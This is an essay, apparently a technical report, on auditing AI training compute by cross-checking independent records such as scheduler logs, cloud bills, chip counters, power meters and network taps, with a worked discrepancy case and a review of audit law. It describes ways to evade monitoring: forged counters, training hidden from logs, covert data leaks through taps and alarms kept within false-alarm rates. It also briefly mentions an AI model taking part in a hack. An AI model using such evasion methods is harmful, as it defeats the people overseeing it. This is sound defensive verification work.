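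Knight and Leveson had the stronger case that the programs did not fail independently, but their data also show that voting helps. On average, a single program failed in about 700 of the million cases, while a group of three failed in about 40, a roughly 18-fold improvement. If the programs had failed independently, a group of three would have failed in about one case, an improvement of more than 600-fold.

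In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI. Two or more programs failed together in 429 cases, against 115 expected. Voting in groups of three cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. Many of the programs made the same geometrical mistake, drawing a circle through three points instead of finding the smallest circle that contains them.

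Two people who estimate training compute separately could make the same kind of mistake. Nvidia's data sheet for the H100 lists a peak speed of 1,979 teraFLOP/s, but this applies only when the chip can skip half of the numbers because they are zeros. Otherwise the peak is 989. If a developer and an auditor each start from 21.6 million GPU-hours, assume 40% utilization, and use the higher speed when the lower one applies, both will report 6.2 × 10^25 FLOP, twice the correct figure.

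Knight and Leveson could find shared mistakes by checking against a trusted program, but an auditor usually has nothing comparable for a real training run. The students were also trying to get the right answer, whereas a developer that knows the auditor's formula could look for work that the formula undercounts.

### Making instruments different on purpose

Engineers respond to shared failures with *diversity*, which means making redundant equipment different in ways that matter. Each kind of difference protects against a particular cause:

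| What differs | What it protects against | Possible use in compute records |
|---|---|---|
| Physical principle | Conditions that upset one kind of sensor | An electricity meter as well as chip counters |
| Maker | A defect in one product | Power meters from two manufacturers |
| Software | A bug in one program | Separately written programs for the bill and the log |
| Source of data | One wrong input | A physical count as well as the inventory file |
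| Maintenance staff | The same mistake on every device | Different technicians to calibrate each set of meters |

Nuclear regulators ask plant operators to look for these causes in advance. According to Bao and colleagues' summary of SECY-18-0090, a 2018 US policy paper, operators should keep assessing whether software could make several safety systems fail at once. For the systems that shut down a reactor or respond to an accident, operators should carry out a "defense-in-depth and diversity" analysis, which must show that they have found the weak points and dealt with them adequately.

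The policy doesn't require different equipment everywhere. Bao and colleagues point out that diversity is expensive and that some shared failures would hardly affect a plant's safety. They also say US guidance is unclear about when an operator may stop considering a possible shared failure.

One cautious industry method assumes that the shared software has already failed, then calculates how much the risk to the plant would rise. An auditor could similarly assume that the scheduler log is wrong, set aside every record that depends on it, and see what evidence is left.

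Separation and diversity protect redundant systems against different kinds of faults. *Représentation des défaillances de cause commune d'un système programmé de grande taille* (Deleuze, Brinzei and Villaume, 2014) models a nuclear protection system with four identical divisions. The divisions are physically and electrically separate, so a local fault such as overheating is less likely to reach all of them. But separation alone wouldn't protect them from a mistake in software they all use, so each division has two subsystems that carry out the same function with different inputs and processing.

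Technicians test each of the four divisions every 18 months, staggering the tests so that one is due every four and a half months. This makes them less likely to repeat a mistake in all four before anyone notices. The supplier of the electronics claimed that automatic self-tests would find every failure in its circuit boards. Deleuze and colleagues assumed the tests would find 85%, to allow for human errors such as wrong settings. A compute auditor should be similarly cautious about a vendor's claim that its telemetry detects all its own faults.

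Deleuze and colleagues write that diversity reduces common-cause failures but never eliminates them. Experiments with AI-written programs support this. Ron and colleagues looked at pairs in which both programs had failed at least once. The two programs failed in exactly the same cases in 65% of pairs written by the same coding agent and 55% of pairs written by different agents.

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested twelve AI models on 224 programming problems. Voting among five programs from different models raised the share of fully correct results from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the improvement possible if the programs had failed independently. When all the programs came from one model, the figure fell below 30%. If a developer and a cloud provider both use AI to write their accounting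 software, the two systems may also share faults, though using different models may reduce the overlap.

These measures protect against accidents, but an auditor who suspects deception may need records under separate control. Suppose a developer buys power meters from two makers and has two teams maintain them, but stores all the readings in its own database. The meters are unlikely to fail together, but the developer can change both sets of readings. Two identical meters would be more vulnerable to a manufacturing defect, but if the auditor owned one and collected its readings directly, the developer couldn't alter both records just by editing its database. Nuclear inspectors get the same protection by weighing some of the material themselves. If an auditor can't have both, separate control is probably more useful than a second maker.

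## Finding the shared sources in AI compute records

Two records can come from different companies, in different formats, and still depend on the same file. To find shared sources like this, an auditor has to trace both totals back to the chips that did the work and look for every source they have in common along the way.

### Tracing two totals back to the chips

The auditor can do this in four steps:

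1. Start with the total in each record and ask what produced it, then what produced that, until the path ends at a running chip, a cable or a meter.
2. At each step, write down the program, the clock, the list of machines, the maker of the equipment and the people who can change the result.
3. Mark everything that appears on both paths.
4. For each marked item, assume it is wrong and work out what each record would show.

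In the running example, the developer's total of 20.9 million GPU-hours comes from a database of jobs. The scheduler fills this database using the clock of the machine it runs on and a configuration file that lists the available chips. The provider's total of 21.6 million comes from a billing program that adds up the time between each rented machine's start and stop. The program uses the provider's clock and an inventory that lists how many chips each machine contains.

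Both records should trace back to the same chips, since otherwise they wouldn't describe the same work. Any other source they share needs checking. For example, if the scheduler's configuration file is a copy of the provider's inventory, both totals will omit any rack missing from that inventory. A shared omission is much less likely if the provider builds its inventory from purchase records and the developer counts the chips that respond when the scheduler starts.

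The fourth step is necessary because some shared items are harmless. The auditor is looking for anything that could change both records without changing the work. Both records depend on the same electricity supply, but a power cut that stops the chips also lowers the true total, so neither record becomes wrong. A mistake in a shared price list distorts the cost but not the GPU-hours.

### One source, one clock or one list

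The overlap is complete when one record is a copy of the other. Cloud companies usually let customers download their usage data, and a developer that copies this data into its own log also copies every error in the provider's metering. Partial copying is harder to notice. A developer might time its own jobs but take the number of chips in each machine from the provider. If the provider's inventory lists seven chips for machines that contain eight, both companies' chip-hour totals will be 12.5% too low, even though they timed the work separately.

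Exact agreement is therefore a warning sign. Records that two companies keep separately should differ slightly because of idle time or late entries. If a developer's log matches the bill to the hour for several months, the developer may have copied the log from the bill, or someone may have reconciled the two before the auditor saw them.

The provider may also run the scheduler for its customer and bill from the scheduler's job records. If the scheduler crashes and loses its record of the last five hours of a job on 2,000 chips, the log and the bill both omit those 10,000 GPU-hours. The auditor can find them only in a record that doesn't come from the scheduler, such as a power reading.

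Errors in a shared clock affect totals less. If the clock is always an hour slow, every job appears to start and end an hour early, but the job's recorded length stays the same. If the clock jumps forward an hour while all 10,000 chips are running, both records gain 10,000 GPU-hours, less than 0.05% of the bill. Clock errors matter more when the auditor compares patterns over time. Suppose a power meter registers heavy use on a night when the log lists only maintenance. An operator that controls the meter's clock could move the readings to another night, when a declared job would explain them. To prevent this, the auditor can give the meter a clock that the operator can't adjust.

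Operators also keep lists of jobs, which can have gaps. Nvidia's *Validating GPU Platforms with Runtime AI Inventory* (2026) describes a tool that Google created and Nvidia now includes in its software for setting up clusters. The tool monitors Kubernetes, a system for running programs across many machines, and writes a record for each AI job it recognises. It covers only certain kinds of job, and only in parts of the cluster where the operator has turned recording on. If a developer's log and a provider's usage report both draw on this list, a training program that the tool doesn't recognise will be missing from both.

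The article also warns that two machines can run different code under the same label if someone replaces the code between downloads. Two records that copy the label would then agree on what ran, but both could be wrong.

### Readings that pass through the chip vendor

Many monitoring programs display the same underlying measurements. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* describes WattAMeter, an open-source program that logs power use across many machines. For Nvidia chips, it reads Nvidia's software library, NVML. The developer's dashboard and the provider's may well read the same library. If they do, a driver update that makes NVML report power 5% too low will make all three tools' readings 5% too low.

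Sometimes two records share only some of their sources. The slow readings that researchers found in the nvidia-smi tool didn't affect programs that read the library directly, but a faulty sensor would affect both. The records may also depend on the same operator. Monfared and colleagues point out that anyone with full control of the host machine can reset, forge or suppress the chip's counters.

Nvidia now keeps records of chips held by other companies. In 2025 it offered data-center operators an optional service, Fleet Intelligence, in which each machine sends readings from its chips to an outside cloud service. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require Fleet Intelligence for "neoclouds" (companies whose main business is renting out AI chips) outside the United States. The tool lets them verify the identity and location of their chips for audits by the US export-control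 agency. Nvidia says the service covers more than 100,000 data-center chips.

This helps an auditor, because an operator can't edit readings that Nvidia already holds. Nvidia has also published the code of the program that collects them. But Nvidia supplies almost everything else in the process: the counters, the keys that sign the evidence, the reference values and the service that decides whether a chip passes. It offers Fleet Intelligence free to owners, operators and cloud tenants, so a developer and its cloud provider could each give an auditor a Fleet Intelligence report based on the same counters.

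The signed check confirms that a chip is genuine and that nobody has tampered with its configuration. It doesn't identify the work the chip is doing, and the H100s in the running example can't use it, since Nvidia supports it only on the newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips. According to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), the location check is accurate to about 20 miles at best and can't show who is using a chip. Someone also has to install the program on each machine, so it won't find any that the operator left out.

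### Measuring without the vendor's counters

Monfared and colleagues tried to avoid the counters altogether. In their scheme, an auditor sends a chip a problem and times the answer on a clock outside the operator's control. A chip that is busy with other work takes longer to reply. They designed four kinds of problem, each of which loads a different part of the chip:

- In a search puzzle, the chip tries inputs until one produces a hash, a short code computed from the input, below a set value. If each try has a one-in-a-million chance, the chip needs a million tries on average. The puzzle also occupies much of the chip's memory.
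- In a sequential puzzle, the chip has to finish each step before it can start the next, so extra processors don't speed it up.
- A large matrix multiplication loads the units that do most of the work in AI training.
- A memory test measures how fast the chip can read some data, which shows whether the data are in its own memory or somewhere else.

Each problem includes a fresh random number, so the operator can't prepare answers in advance. The auditor averages the times over many rounds and compares the average with a limit. If a chip should complete at least two rounds a second, for example, the average must be no more than half a second. Search times vary by luck, and their typical spread is as large as their average, so the auditor needs about 100 rounds to know the average to within 10%.

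This method doesn't rely on the counters or the operator's clock, but it still relies on the chip and the list of chips. A chip that isn't on the list never receives a puzzle. The auditor also can't be sure which chip replied. Monfared and colleagues say that ordinary processors, small GPUs and remote clouds would struggle to return the matrix answers in time, but an identical idle chip in the next rack might be able to. They present the measurements as rough indicators of use, not as proof. The puzzles also take time and electricity away from other work.

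### Conversion factors and reference recordings

Two people could get the same wrong number of operations by both using the wrong one of the H100's two listed peak speeds. They could also do so by both assuming the wrong number format, because a chip's peak speed depends on the format. Kimpson and colleagues list four peaks for Nvidia's A100, including 312 trillion operations per second for 16-bit floating-point numbers and 624 trillion for 8-bit integers. Suppose a developer and an auditor each count 1 million A100 GPU-hours, assume 40% utilization and use the 16-bit peak. Both get 4.5 × 10^23 operations. If the chips worked with 8-bit integers at 40% of the higher peak, the correct number is 9.0 × 10^23.

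The legal effect of that mistake would depend on the jurisdiction, because California's threshold includes integer operations while the EU's counts only floating-point ones. Under either rule, the auditor needs to get the number format from the code or a measurement, since relying on the developer's statement would put the same error into both calculations.

Reference recordings need the same scrutiny. Kimpson found that if an operator runs training while the auditor is making these recordings, the auditor's monitor can later fail to detect hidden training, and a test with known training may not expose the problem. An auditor tracing a sensor's readings should therefore also trace the recordings used to set the alarm threshold.

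The research on current sensors also has shared sources. Gargiulo and Kulp recorded a single Nvidia H200 NVL, and Kimpson did the same in a later study. Amodo Design hosted both studies, and both used a current probe from the same manufacturer. Kimpson also adapted the earlier study's list of signal features. A peculiarity of that chip model or that site could therefore have helped both studies detect training. A study of another chip at another site would add more than a third study on the same equipment.

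### Who owns the records

A developer that owns its data centers can have separate sensors, programs and clocks and still control all of them. Meta, for example, chose how to correct its own cluster's inaccurate power readings. At such a company, the data-center department may charge the research department for chip time. The charge looks like an invoice, but no money leaves the company and no outsider loses anything if it is wrong.

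The auditor then has to look for outsiders with records about the site, such as the electricity company's meter reading and the chip supplier's delivery papers. If the supplier delivered 12,500 chips and the developer's inventory lists 10,000, the developer has to explain where the others went. Baker and colleagues suggest checking the location and owner of random samples of chips from manufacture to destruction. They also mention financial audits, to see whether a company's cash flows add up. They treat these as a supplement because a company could forge the documents, although whistleblower programs would make that riskier.

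Renting compute from another company provides a less independent check when that company has invested in its customer. Microsoft said in October 2025 that it held about 27% of OpenAI, which had agreed to buy a further $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. In November 2025, Microsoft and Nvidia announced that they would invest in Anthropic, Microsoft up to $5 billion and Nvidia up to $10 billion, and Anthropic committed to buying $30 billion of computing from Microsoft. That deal linked Anthropic financially to both its cloud provider and the maker of its chips.

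A provider normally has a good reason to bill for everything it supplies. In the example where 2,500 chips are missing from the inventory, the bill leaves out 5.4 million GPU-hours, which would cost the provider $10.8 million at $2 an hour. But if the provider had a $5 billion stake in the developer, a rise of about 0.2% in its value would make up for the loss. An auditor can therefore rely less on the provider's wish to be paid, and should ask for proof of payment as well as the invoice. Even that may not exist if the provider invests partly by giving the developer free computing credits. None of this suggests that any of these companies has falsified a bill.

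### Which pairs of records share the least

The table ranks four pairs from most overlap to least, for a case where the developer rents its chips from an unrelated company and the auditor owns the network tap, a device that copies or records passing data.

| Pair | What they share | What stays separate | What the comparison can test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log and chip counters | The host machines, their clock, the list of chips and whoever controls the software | The scheduler's timing and the chip's own measurements | Whether allocated chips were busy |
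| Log and invoice | Often the chip inventory; sometimes the scheduler or clock | The billing system and the provider's interest in payment | GPU-hours, fairly closely |
| Log and utility meter | The operator's figure for cooling and other overhead; the list of sites | The meter, its clock and its owner | Electricity use, to within several percent at best |
| Invoice and network tap | The list of buildings and cables | Almost everything else | Data entering and leaving the site; only a rough guide to computing |

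This order changes with the circumstances. If the provider bills from the same scheduler that fills the developer's log, the log and the invoice share more sources than the log and the chip counters do. If the developer owns the site, there is no outside invoice, so both pairs that include an invoice lose most of their value as cross-checks.

The pairs of records that share the least also tend to give the least precise comparisons, so an auditor needs more than one kind of pair. With 2,500 chips missing from the inventory, the log and the invoice still differ by only 3.2%. But 12,500 busy chips use about 25% more electricity than 10,000, which should stand out even if the estimate of the site's overhead is 8% wrong. A rack of 36 idle chips would not be noticeable in the utility meter's readings, but a developer and a provider with separate inventories could find it by comparing counts.

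A developer may worry that an auditor's network tap will steal its secrets, and an auditor may worry that a developer's tap will report false data. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a tap in which no processor has to be trusted by both sides.

Their device sits on the connections between a data center and the outside world. It hashes the traffic and sends the auditor only the hashes. A passive splitter, which divides the light in an optical fibre, gives the developer a copy of this output so that it can confirm that only hashes get through. Both sides can record when each hash arrives, so neither has to rely on the other's clock. The device also overwrites parts of the data packets that could carry hidden messages. It does this with random numbers, which it generates by combining a secret number from each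 side. Each side commits to its number before seeing the other's.

The developer keeps the original data. Later, the auditor picks hashes at random, and the developer must send the data behind them to a secure facility for checking. Each hash works like a fingerprint, so any change to the data would show. If 0.1% of the records are false, checking 3,200 at random gives a 96% chance of finding at least one.

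The design still works only if data has no other way out of the building, such as an extra cable or a hidden radio. It also can't detect computing whose results stay inside. Results could also leave through the tap, hidden in small variations in ordinary replies. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that, in the worst case, a cluster of 200,000 chips could leak about 40 megabits a second this way, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in less than three days. They have not yet built and tested the device.

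### Are six layers of verification independent?

Baker and colleagues argue that governments could eventually check compliance with an AI agreement through six "largely independent" layers. One uses security features inside the AI chips. Two use outside devices: network taps and analog sensors such as power meters. The other three rely on people, through whistleblower programs, staff interviews and national intelligence agencies. Each layer is meant to be enough on its own for every task, from confirming declared work to finding hidden data centers.

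The layers depend on the chip vendor to different degrees. A chip's own security features depend on it heavily. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* explains that on the H100, these features start from keys that the manufacturer builds into the chip, and the chip then checks that its firmware carries a valid signature. Taps and sensors can come from other suppliers, and their designers can put security ahead of speed. An employee who reports a secret training run needs no special hardware. A flaw in Nvidia's firmware wouldn't change the reading of an outside power meter or stop an employee from reporting a run.

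Even so, the layers are connected in several ways. All of them check what the developer has declared about its chips and their use, and the sensor layer depends especially heavily on those declarations. Kimpson and colleagues assume that the declared work really ran, then calculate how much extra work a perfect power meter could miss. In the worst case, the missed work equals 116% of what the machine could do in the declared number format. The figure can exceed 100% because hidden work may use a faster format. It falls to 5.9% under further restrictions, including that the auditor can rerun the declared work under the observed conditions.

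A power meter therefore cannot confirm the declaration alone, and Baker and colleagues pair it with rerunning parts of the work on trusted chips. If those chips are the same model as the developer's, a flaw built into that chip model could distort both the original run and the rerun. Baker and colleagues also suggest converting the code to run on the auditor's own hardware.

The chip layer would also depend partly on the intelligence layer. Chips could be designed to block forbidden work, but governments would first have to find chip factories and older clusters, probably with the help of human sources and satellite images. This dependence is a serious weakness, because a country that wants to cheat needs to get past only one of the checks. If several layers use the same weak method to look for hidden data centers, the extra layers add little to the search.

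One cause could also weaken several layers at once. Baker and colleagues note that training spread over thousands of consumer devices would undermine all the layers that monitor AI chips. The three personnel layers depend on many people knowing what a company does. Published contributor lists have 287 names for OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google's Gemini. If AI takes over much of this work, fewer people will be able to report a violation or accidentally reveal one in an interview.

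Suppose each layer has a 20% chance of missing a violation. If all six are independent, they all miss it about once in 16,000 cases. If the three technical layers always fail together, and so do the three personnel layers, but the two groups fail independently of each other, all six miss it once in 25. The true figure probably lies between the two. "Largely independent" seems a fair description of the relationship between the technical and personnel layers, but it is much less convincing for the layers within each group.

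### Testing whether two records are independent

Tracing relies on documents and interviews, and may miss a link that nobody remembers. An auditor can also look for links by experiment.

The simplest test is to run a job of known size. If the auditor runs 1,000 chips for 24 hours, both records should show 24,000 GPU-hours. If both show 23,000, they probably share a fault. If both show 24,000, both systems at least record this kind of job correctly on these chips. But a log that the developer copied from the bill would pass this test too, and so would two records that omit the same unlisted machines. The operator may also take more care with a job it knows to be a test, so ordinary staff should submit some of the test jobs under ordinary names.

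An auditor can learn more by deliberately putting an error into one path. Suppose the developer agrees to remove an eight-chip machine from its scheduler's configuration file for a day while the machine keeps running. If the provider's bill falls by 192 GPU-hours, the bill depends on that file. If the bill stays the same, the provider doesn't read the file, but both companies may have copied their machine lists from an older one. A mistake in the older list would remain in both, and the test wouldn't find it.

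Changing one clock or one piece of software works similarly. The auditor could set the clock on a few test machines ten minutes fast and see which records' timestamps shift. Or the operator could install a new driver on half the chips. If the two records change together on that half, both depend on the driver. This test can't reveal a bug that is in both versions of the driver. It also does little to show whether both records depend on the vendor, because the same company makes both drivers.

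After running enough jobs of known size, the auditor can subtract the true figure from each record and see whether the remaining errors occur together. If both records are accurate in 30 of 40 tests but about 2% too low in the ten run during software updates, they probably share some part of the update process. If no pattern appears, the tests may not have included the conditions that cause a fault. A fault that affects one job in 100 has a 67% chance of not appearing in 40 tests.

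None of these experiments can rule out coordinated false reporting. A developer and a cloud provider that share no software, clocks or inventories could record every test job correctly and still agree on a false total for everything else. Baker and colleagues consider an even harder case, in which a government coordinates chip designers, manufacturers, cloud providers and users against the inspectors.

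To detect an agreement like that, the auditor needs evidence from a source that isn't part of it, such as an employee, an electricity company or the auditor's own meter. An unannounced count of the machines would also reveal the missing 2,500 chips if they are in a building the auditor knows about.

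## Investigating a discrepancy and reporting what remains

The 3.2% gap in the running example exceeds the two-standard-error threshold of 2.8%, so the auditor opens an inquiry. The auditor has to account for the missing 700,000 GPU-hours before either company can change its records.

### From an alarm to an explanation

The auditor should first copy both totals and the raw data behind them, including the scheduler's job entries and the provider's start and stop times. The auditor should also ask both companies to switch off automatic deletion. It is best to do this before telling anyone which dates look wrong.

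The next step is to recheck the unit, period and scope, ideally by having a second person repeat the calculation from the raw data. Here both records are in GPU-hours and cover the same 10,000 chips over the same 90 days, so no conversion is needed. Hourly rounding could explain at most 10,000 GPU-hours of the discrepancy.

The auditor then breaks the totals down by site, week and job to locate the gap. Suppose the chips are at two sites, and the records differ by 5,000 GPU-hours at the first and 695,000 at the second. Nearly all of the second site's gap falls within 20 days, when the provider billed for 180 eight-chip machines on which the log shows no jobs. Those machines account for 691,200 GPU-hours (180 × 8 × 20 × 24). The other 8,800 GPU-hours of the total gap are scattered over the rest of the rental. Random errors wouldn't leave 180 machines blank for 20 days, so the auditor needs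 to find out what the machines were doing.

The auditor can't answer that from the log or the bill, and so needs a third record that doesn't depend on the same software and lists, such as readings from electricity meters on the racks. *INSIGHT-HPC* (2026) describes a monitoring system for supercomputers that automatically compares power readings with the scheduler's records. In one test, researchers introduced an extra 130 watts on an idle machine with no scheduled job, and the alert lasted for the same 240 minutes as the extra power. In another case, a scheduled job raised a machine's power from 690 watts to bursts near 915. The system's first check flagged the jump, but two further checks found routine work and no physical inconsistency, so the operators received no alert.

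A site visit can also provide a third record, but inspectors have to check that the machines work. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes a US indictment of three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro. The men allegedly smuggled servers to China and showed inspectors non-working replicas with the manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers.

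Finally, the auditor asks the developer for an explanation that someone else can check. *LLMs, You Can Evaluate It!* (2026), a study of reports by computer-security teams, includes feedback on a report that dismissed an alert as a false positive. The report's writer said the suspicious traffic was for business purposes but didn't explain how its odd pattern fitted normal business traffic. Similarly, a developer who tells an auditor only that the missing hours were "just maintenance" hasn't explained how maintenance accounts for them.

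Repeating a measurement until it looks normal doesn't explain the abnormal result. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) describes an engineer who saw a six-point swing in a model's test results and thought of three possible causes. The engineer reran the test, got a normal score and sent out the report. When an auditor asked which cause it was, the engineer could say only that the published numbers didn't depend on the answer. The auditors recommended that the team track unresolved problems and give each one an owner, so that nobody forgets them.

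### One gap, two endings

The 1,440 H100s in the blank machines would have used about 690 megawatt-hours if they were busy for all 20 days, based on Parshall's estimate of about one kilowatt per busy chip. If they were idle and drew a quarter as much power, they would have used about 170 megawatt-hours.

In the first ending, the rack meters recorded 170 megawatt-hours. The developer says that a failed network switch cut the machines off, and that the provider kept charging because they were still reserved. The auditor compares this account with the provider's repair ticket, the supplier's delivery note for a new switch, and network records that show almost no traffic to the machines. The dates all match. The auditor enters 691,200 GPU-hours as repair time and lists the other 8,800 as unresolved, because rounding could explain them but nobody has shown that it did.

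In the second ending, the developer gives the same explanation, but the meters recorded 680 megawatt-hours. Stress tests could explain this, because technicians often run them on repaired machines and they also use a lot of power. But the provider has no repair ticket, and the developer wrote its own ticket the day after the auditor asked about the gap. Storage records show that the machines saved a very large file every hour, as training programs do to protect their progress. An engineer then says in an interview that a manager told the team to start a training run without the scheduler and keep it out of the log.

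The late ticket and the manager's instruction are the evidence of deceit. Without them, the auditor would know that the developer had left out a training run but not whether it meant to hide the run, because a team that bypassed the scheduler for convenience would have left the same gap.

### Why the cause matters

Suppose a hidden training run is worth $50 million to a developer, and getting caught would cost it $200 million. Cheating loses money on average if the chance of getting caught is above 25%. At the two-standard-error threshold, 700,000 hidden GPU-hours set off an alarm 63% of the time. If investigators can trace 80% of those alarms to cheating, the developer's expected penalty is about $100 million. If the developer can pass off three-quarters of the alarms as malfunctions, the expected penalty falls to about $32 million, which is less than the run is worth.

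Treating every alarm as cheating would also fail. An honest developer has a 4.6% chance of a false alarm in each comparison. With four comparisons a year and a $200 million penalty per alarm, it would pay an average of $37 million a year. Few developers would agree to that, and those that did would have less reason to stay honest.

*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya's working paper for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes a way for rival states to check each other's AI data centers. A failed check might come from cheating, from a cosmic ray that flipped a bit in memory or from a mistake in the checking software, and the failure itself doesn't show which. Cankaya calls this the attribution problem, and wants the two sides to test the system beforehand to learn what usually causes false alarms. They would also agree on a series of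 steps, each with more disclosure and investigation than the last, that reliably ends in a finding of either technical error or malice.

For the rented cluster, the agreed steps might look like this:

1. Within two days, the developer gives the auditor daily totals for each site.
2. Within a week, it identifies the machines involved and hands over their repair and network records.
3. If those records don't explain the gap, the auditor reads the power meters and inspects the machines.
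4. If the gap remains, the auditor examines the code and interviews staff.

A missed deadline would move the inquiry to the next step, so the developer couldn't gain by stalling.

The draft of Cankaya's *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* posted online for comment distinguishes three kinds of failure. If the inspected side can't produce data that it promised to keep, or produces different data, it has failed outright. If inspectors rerun a computation and get a different result, they investigate, because the cause could be a false declaration or a technical fault. They also investigate when the two sides' checking computers produce different results. But Cankaya considers what an investigation should involve to be partly a political question and leaves it out of the draft, so the procedure is still only an outline.

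Readers of the online version saw false alarms as a serious weakness. The system would use AI programs to judge whether a model had served a forbidden purpose. One reader expected these programs to flag so much innocent work that a cheat could persuade inspectors to disregard the flags. Another pointed out that the deterrence argument assumes a flag means cheating. A cheat wouldn't have to avoid the checks if it could keep its flags within the usual range of false alarms until inspectors learned to ignore them. This reader also objected to leaving the investigation to politics, because the detector's false-alarm rate limits what any investigator can conclude.

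This objection is strong if the auditor judges each alarm alone, but weaker if the auditor counts them together. If honest records set off an alarm in 4.6% of comparisons and the errors are independent, an honest developer has only about a 1% chance of four or more alarms in 20 comparisons. The two sides could agree that a fourth unexplained alarm triggers a full inspection, whatever excuse is offered for each one. A constant bias in an honest record could also cause repeated alarms, so the inspection would have to check for that first. Counting alarms also wouldn't catch a developer whose hidden work is too small to raise the alarm rate noticeably.

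### Who may see both records

The developer's log may reveal unreleased models, research plans and the datasets it uses. The provider's bill shows negotiated prices, and usage records can expose customers. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, call the general problem a *transparency-security tradeoff*, in which the openness needed to show compliance may make a party less secure.

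A comparison of GPU-hours needs little of this information. Each company can give the auditor a table of dates, sites, machine numbers and GPU-hours. The auditor needs job names, code or staff interviews only for the rows that don't match, which in the running example cover 180 machines for 20 days. For token bills, the companies can replace customer names with code numbers, as long as both use the same number for each customer.

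The simplest arrangement is for a third party to see both tables under a confidentiality agreement and tell each company only where the tables differ. The third party and its tools need to be independent of both companies. According to Stan, METR investigated the Hugging Face hack using a model from the same family as the one that took part in the attack. If models in that family tend to overlook the same things, the investigator could miss what the attacker's model had hidden.

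Rival states may not trust any third party with the data. Cankaya proposes that each side and a third party supply a computer for the comparison, in a sealed room inside the inspected data center. All three computers would receive the same data, and a result would leave the room only if they agreed on it. The result would normally reveal almost nothing beyond which records the computers had checked. A precedent from nuclear inspections is CIVET, a system that analyses radiation measurements of a warhead and shows inspectors only whether it passes. Harack and colleagues suggest doing the comparison in a neutral data center that both sides have verified.

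Even a yes-or-no result can leak information if the auditor can keep asking for comparisons. An auditor who could choose a new threshold each time would need 25 answers to find the exact value of any total below 33 million GPU-hours. The companies should therefore fix the threshold and the number of comparisons beforehand.

### Committing to figures in advance

If the developer sees the provider's bill before handing over its own log, it can adjust the log to match. Cryptographic hashes can prevent this, because any change to a file changes its hash. In practice, nobody can find a second file with the same hash or recover the file's contents from its hash.

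Each evening, the developer and the provider would hash that day's records and send the auditor only the hash. At the end of the quarter, both would hand over the files, and the auditor would hash them again and check that the hashes match. Each company should also add a long random number to its file before hashing it. Without that number, if the file contained only the day's total, anyone could find the total by hashing every whole number up to 240,000, the maximum for 10,000 chips, and seeing which one matched.

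A matching hash proves only that the file hasn't changed since the auditor received the hash, not that the file was ever true or complete. In the second ending, the developer could have left the hidden training run out of its log and hashed that log every evening, and all 90 hashes would match. Hashes also don't make two records independent. If both companies left the same 2,500 chips out of their files, both sets of hashes would still match. And if the developer can see the provider's usage figures during the day, it can copy them before it sends its hash.

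A developer that sends one hash at the end of the quarter has had three months to alter its log. Daily hashes leave much less time, but honest companies will sometimes need to correct a late or mistaken entry. They should add the correction as a new entry with its own hash and leave the original entry in place, so that the auditor can see both.

Hashing each machine's entries separately would let the developer hand over the files for the 180 blank machines and keep the rest private. But the developer would have to keep every original for as long as the auditor may ask for it, which can be expensive for bulky records such as full copies of network traffic. Cankaya notes that a US government memorandum, withdrawn in May 2026, told civilian agencies to keep such copies for 72 hours at its highest level of logging, so an inquiry that began a week after the event would have been too late to use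 them.

### What an honest report contains

A statement that the auditor "found no material discrepancies" tells readers very little, because they don't know how large a gap the auditor would have ignored. For the innocent ending, a useful report would contain:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Discrepancy | The bill shows 21.6 million GPU-hours and the log 20.9 million, a gap of 700,000 or 3.2% |
| Threshold | 2.8%, or two standard errors, chosen before the comparison |
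| Assumed errors | 1% in each record, independent of each other; nobody has measured either figure |
| Known shared points | Both companies use the provider's list of machines, and the auditor didn't count the machines |
| Explained, with evidence | 691,200 GPU-hours on 180 machines under repair, confirmed by meters, network records and a repair ticket |
| Unresolved remainder | 8,800 GPU-hours, or 0.04% of the bill; rounding is possible but unconfirmed |

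The date of the threshold matters because an auditor who chose the threshold afterwards could remove this alarm by using three standard errors instead of two. Readers need the line on shared points because the comparison could not have found a machine missing from the list. If the developer's statement were the only evidence of the repairs, the auditor would have to count the 691,200 GPU-hours as unresolved.

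The auditor should also carry the remainder forward to later quarters. A gap of 8,800 GPU-hours is trivial in one quarter, but repeated gaps in the same direction may be due to a bias or small amounts of hidden work. If the size of the cluster is a trade secret, the public version of the report can give percentages while regulators see the full figures.

### What the new auditor laws require

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* will make Illinois the first state to require annual independent audits of large AI developers. The requirement begins on 1 January 2028 and uses the same compute and revenue thresholds as California's SB 53. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay can't depend on the result. The auditor may see all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, but the developer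 can require the auditor to read them on its premises and can restrict copying or note-taking. These limits could make it hard to preserve a record before someone changes it, but an auditor who can't take a log away could still keep its hash to detect later changes.

The auditor must report whether the developer has substantially complied with the law's section on safety frameworks, and describe and explain any material deviations. The report must also assess the developer's internal controls and describe the audit's methods and the information reviewed. Within 30 days of receiving it, the developer must publish a summary and a copy with appropriate redactions. The description of methods could include a discrepancy threshold and assumed errors, but the law doesn't require either, nor does it require the auditor to report shared sources or any unexplained difference. The law defines the compute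 threshold in a separate section, so it's unclear whether the audit covers the developer's count of operations.

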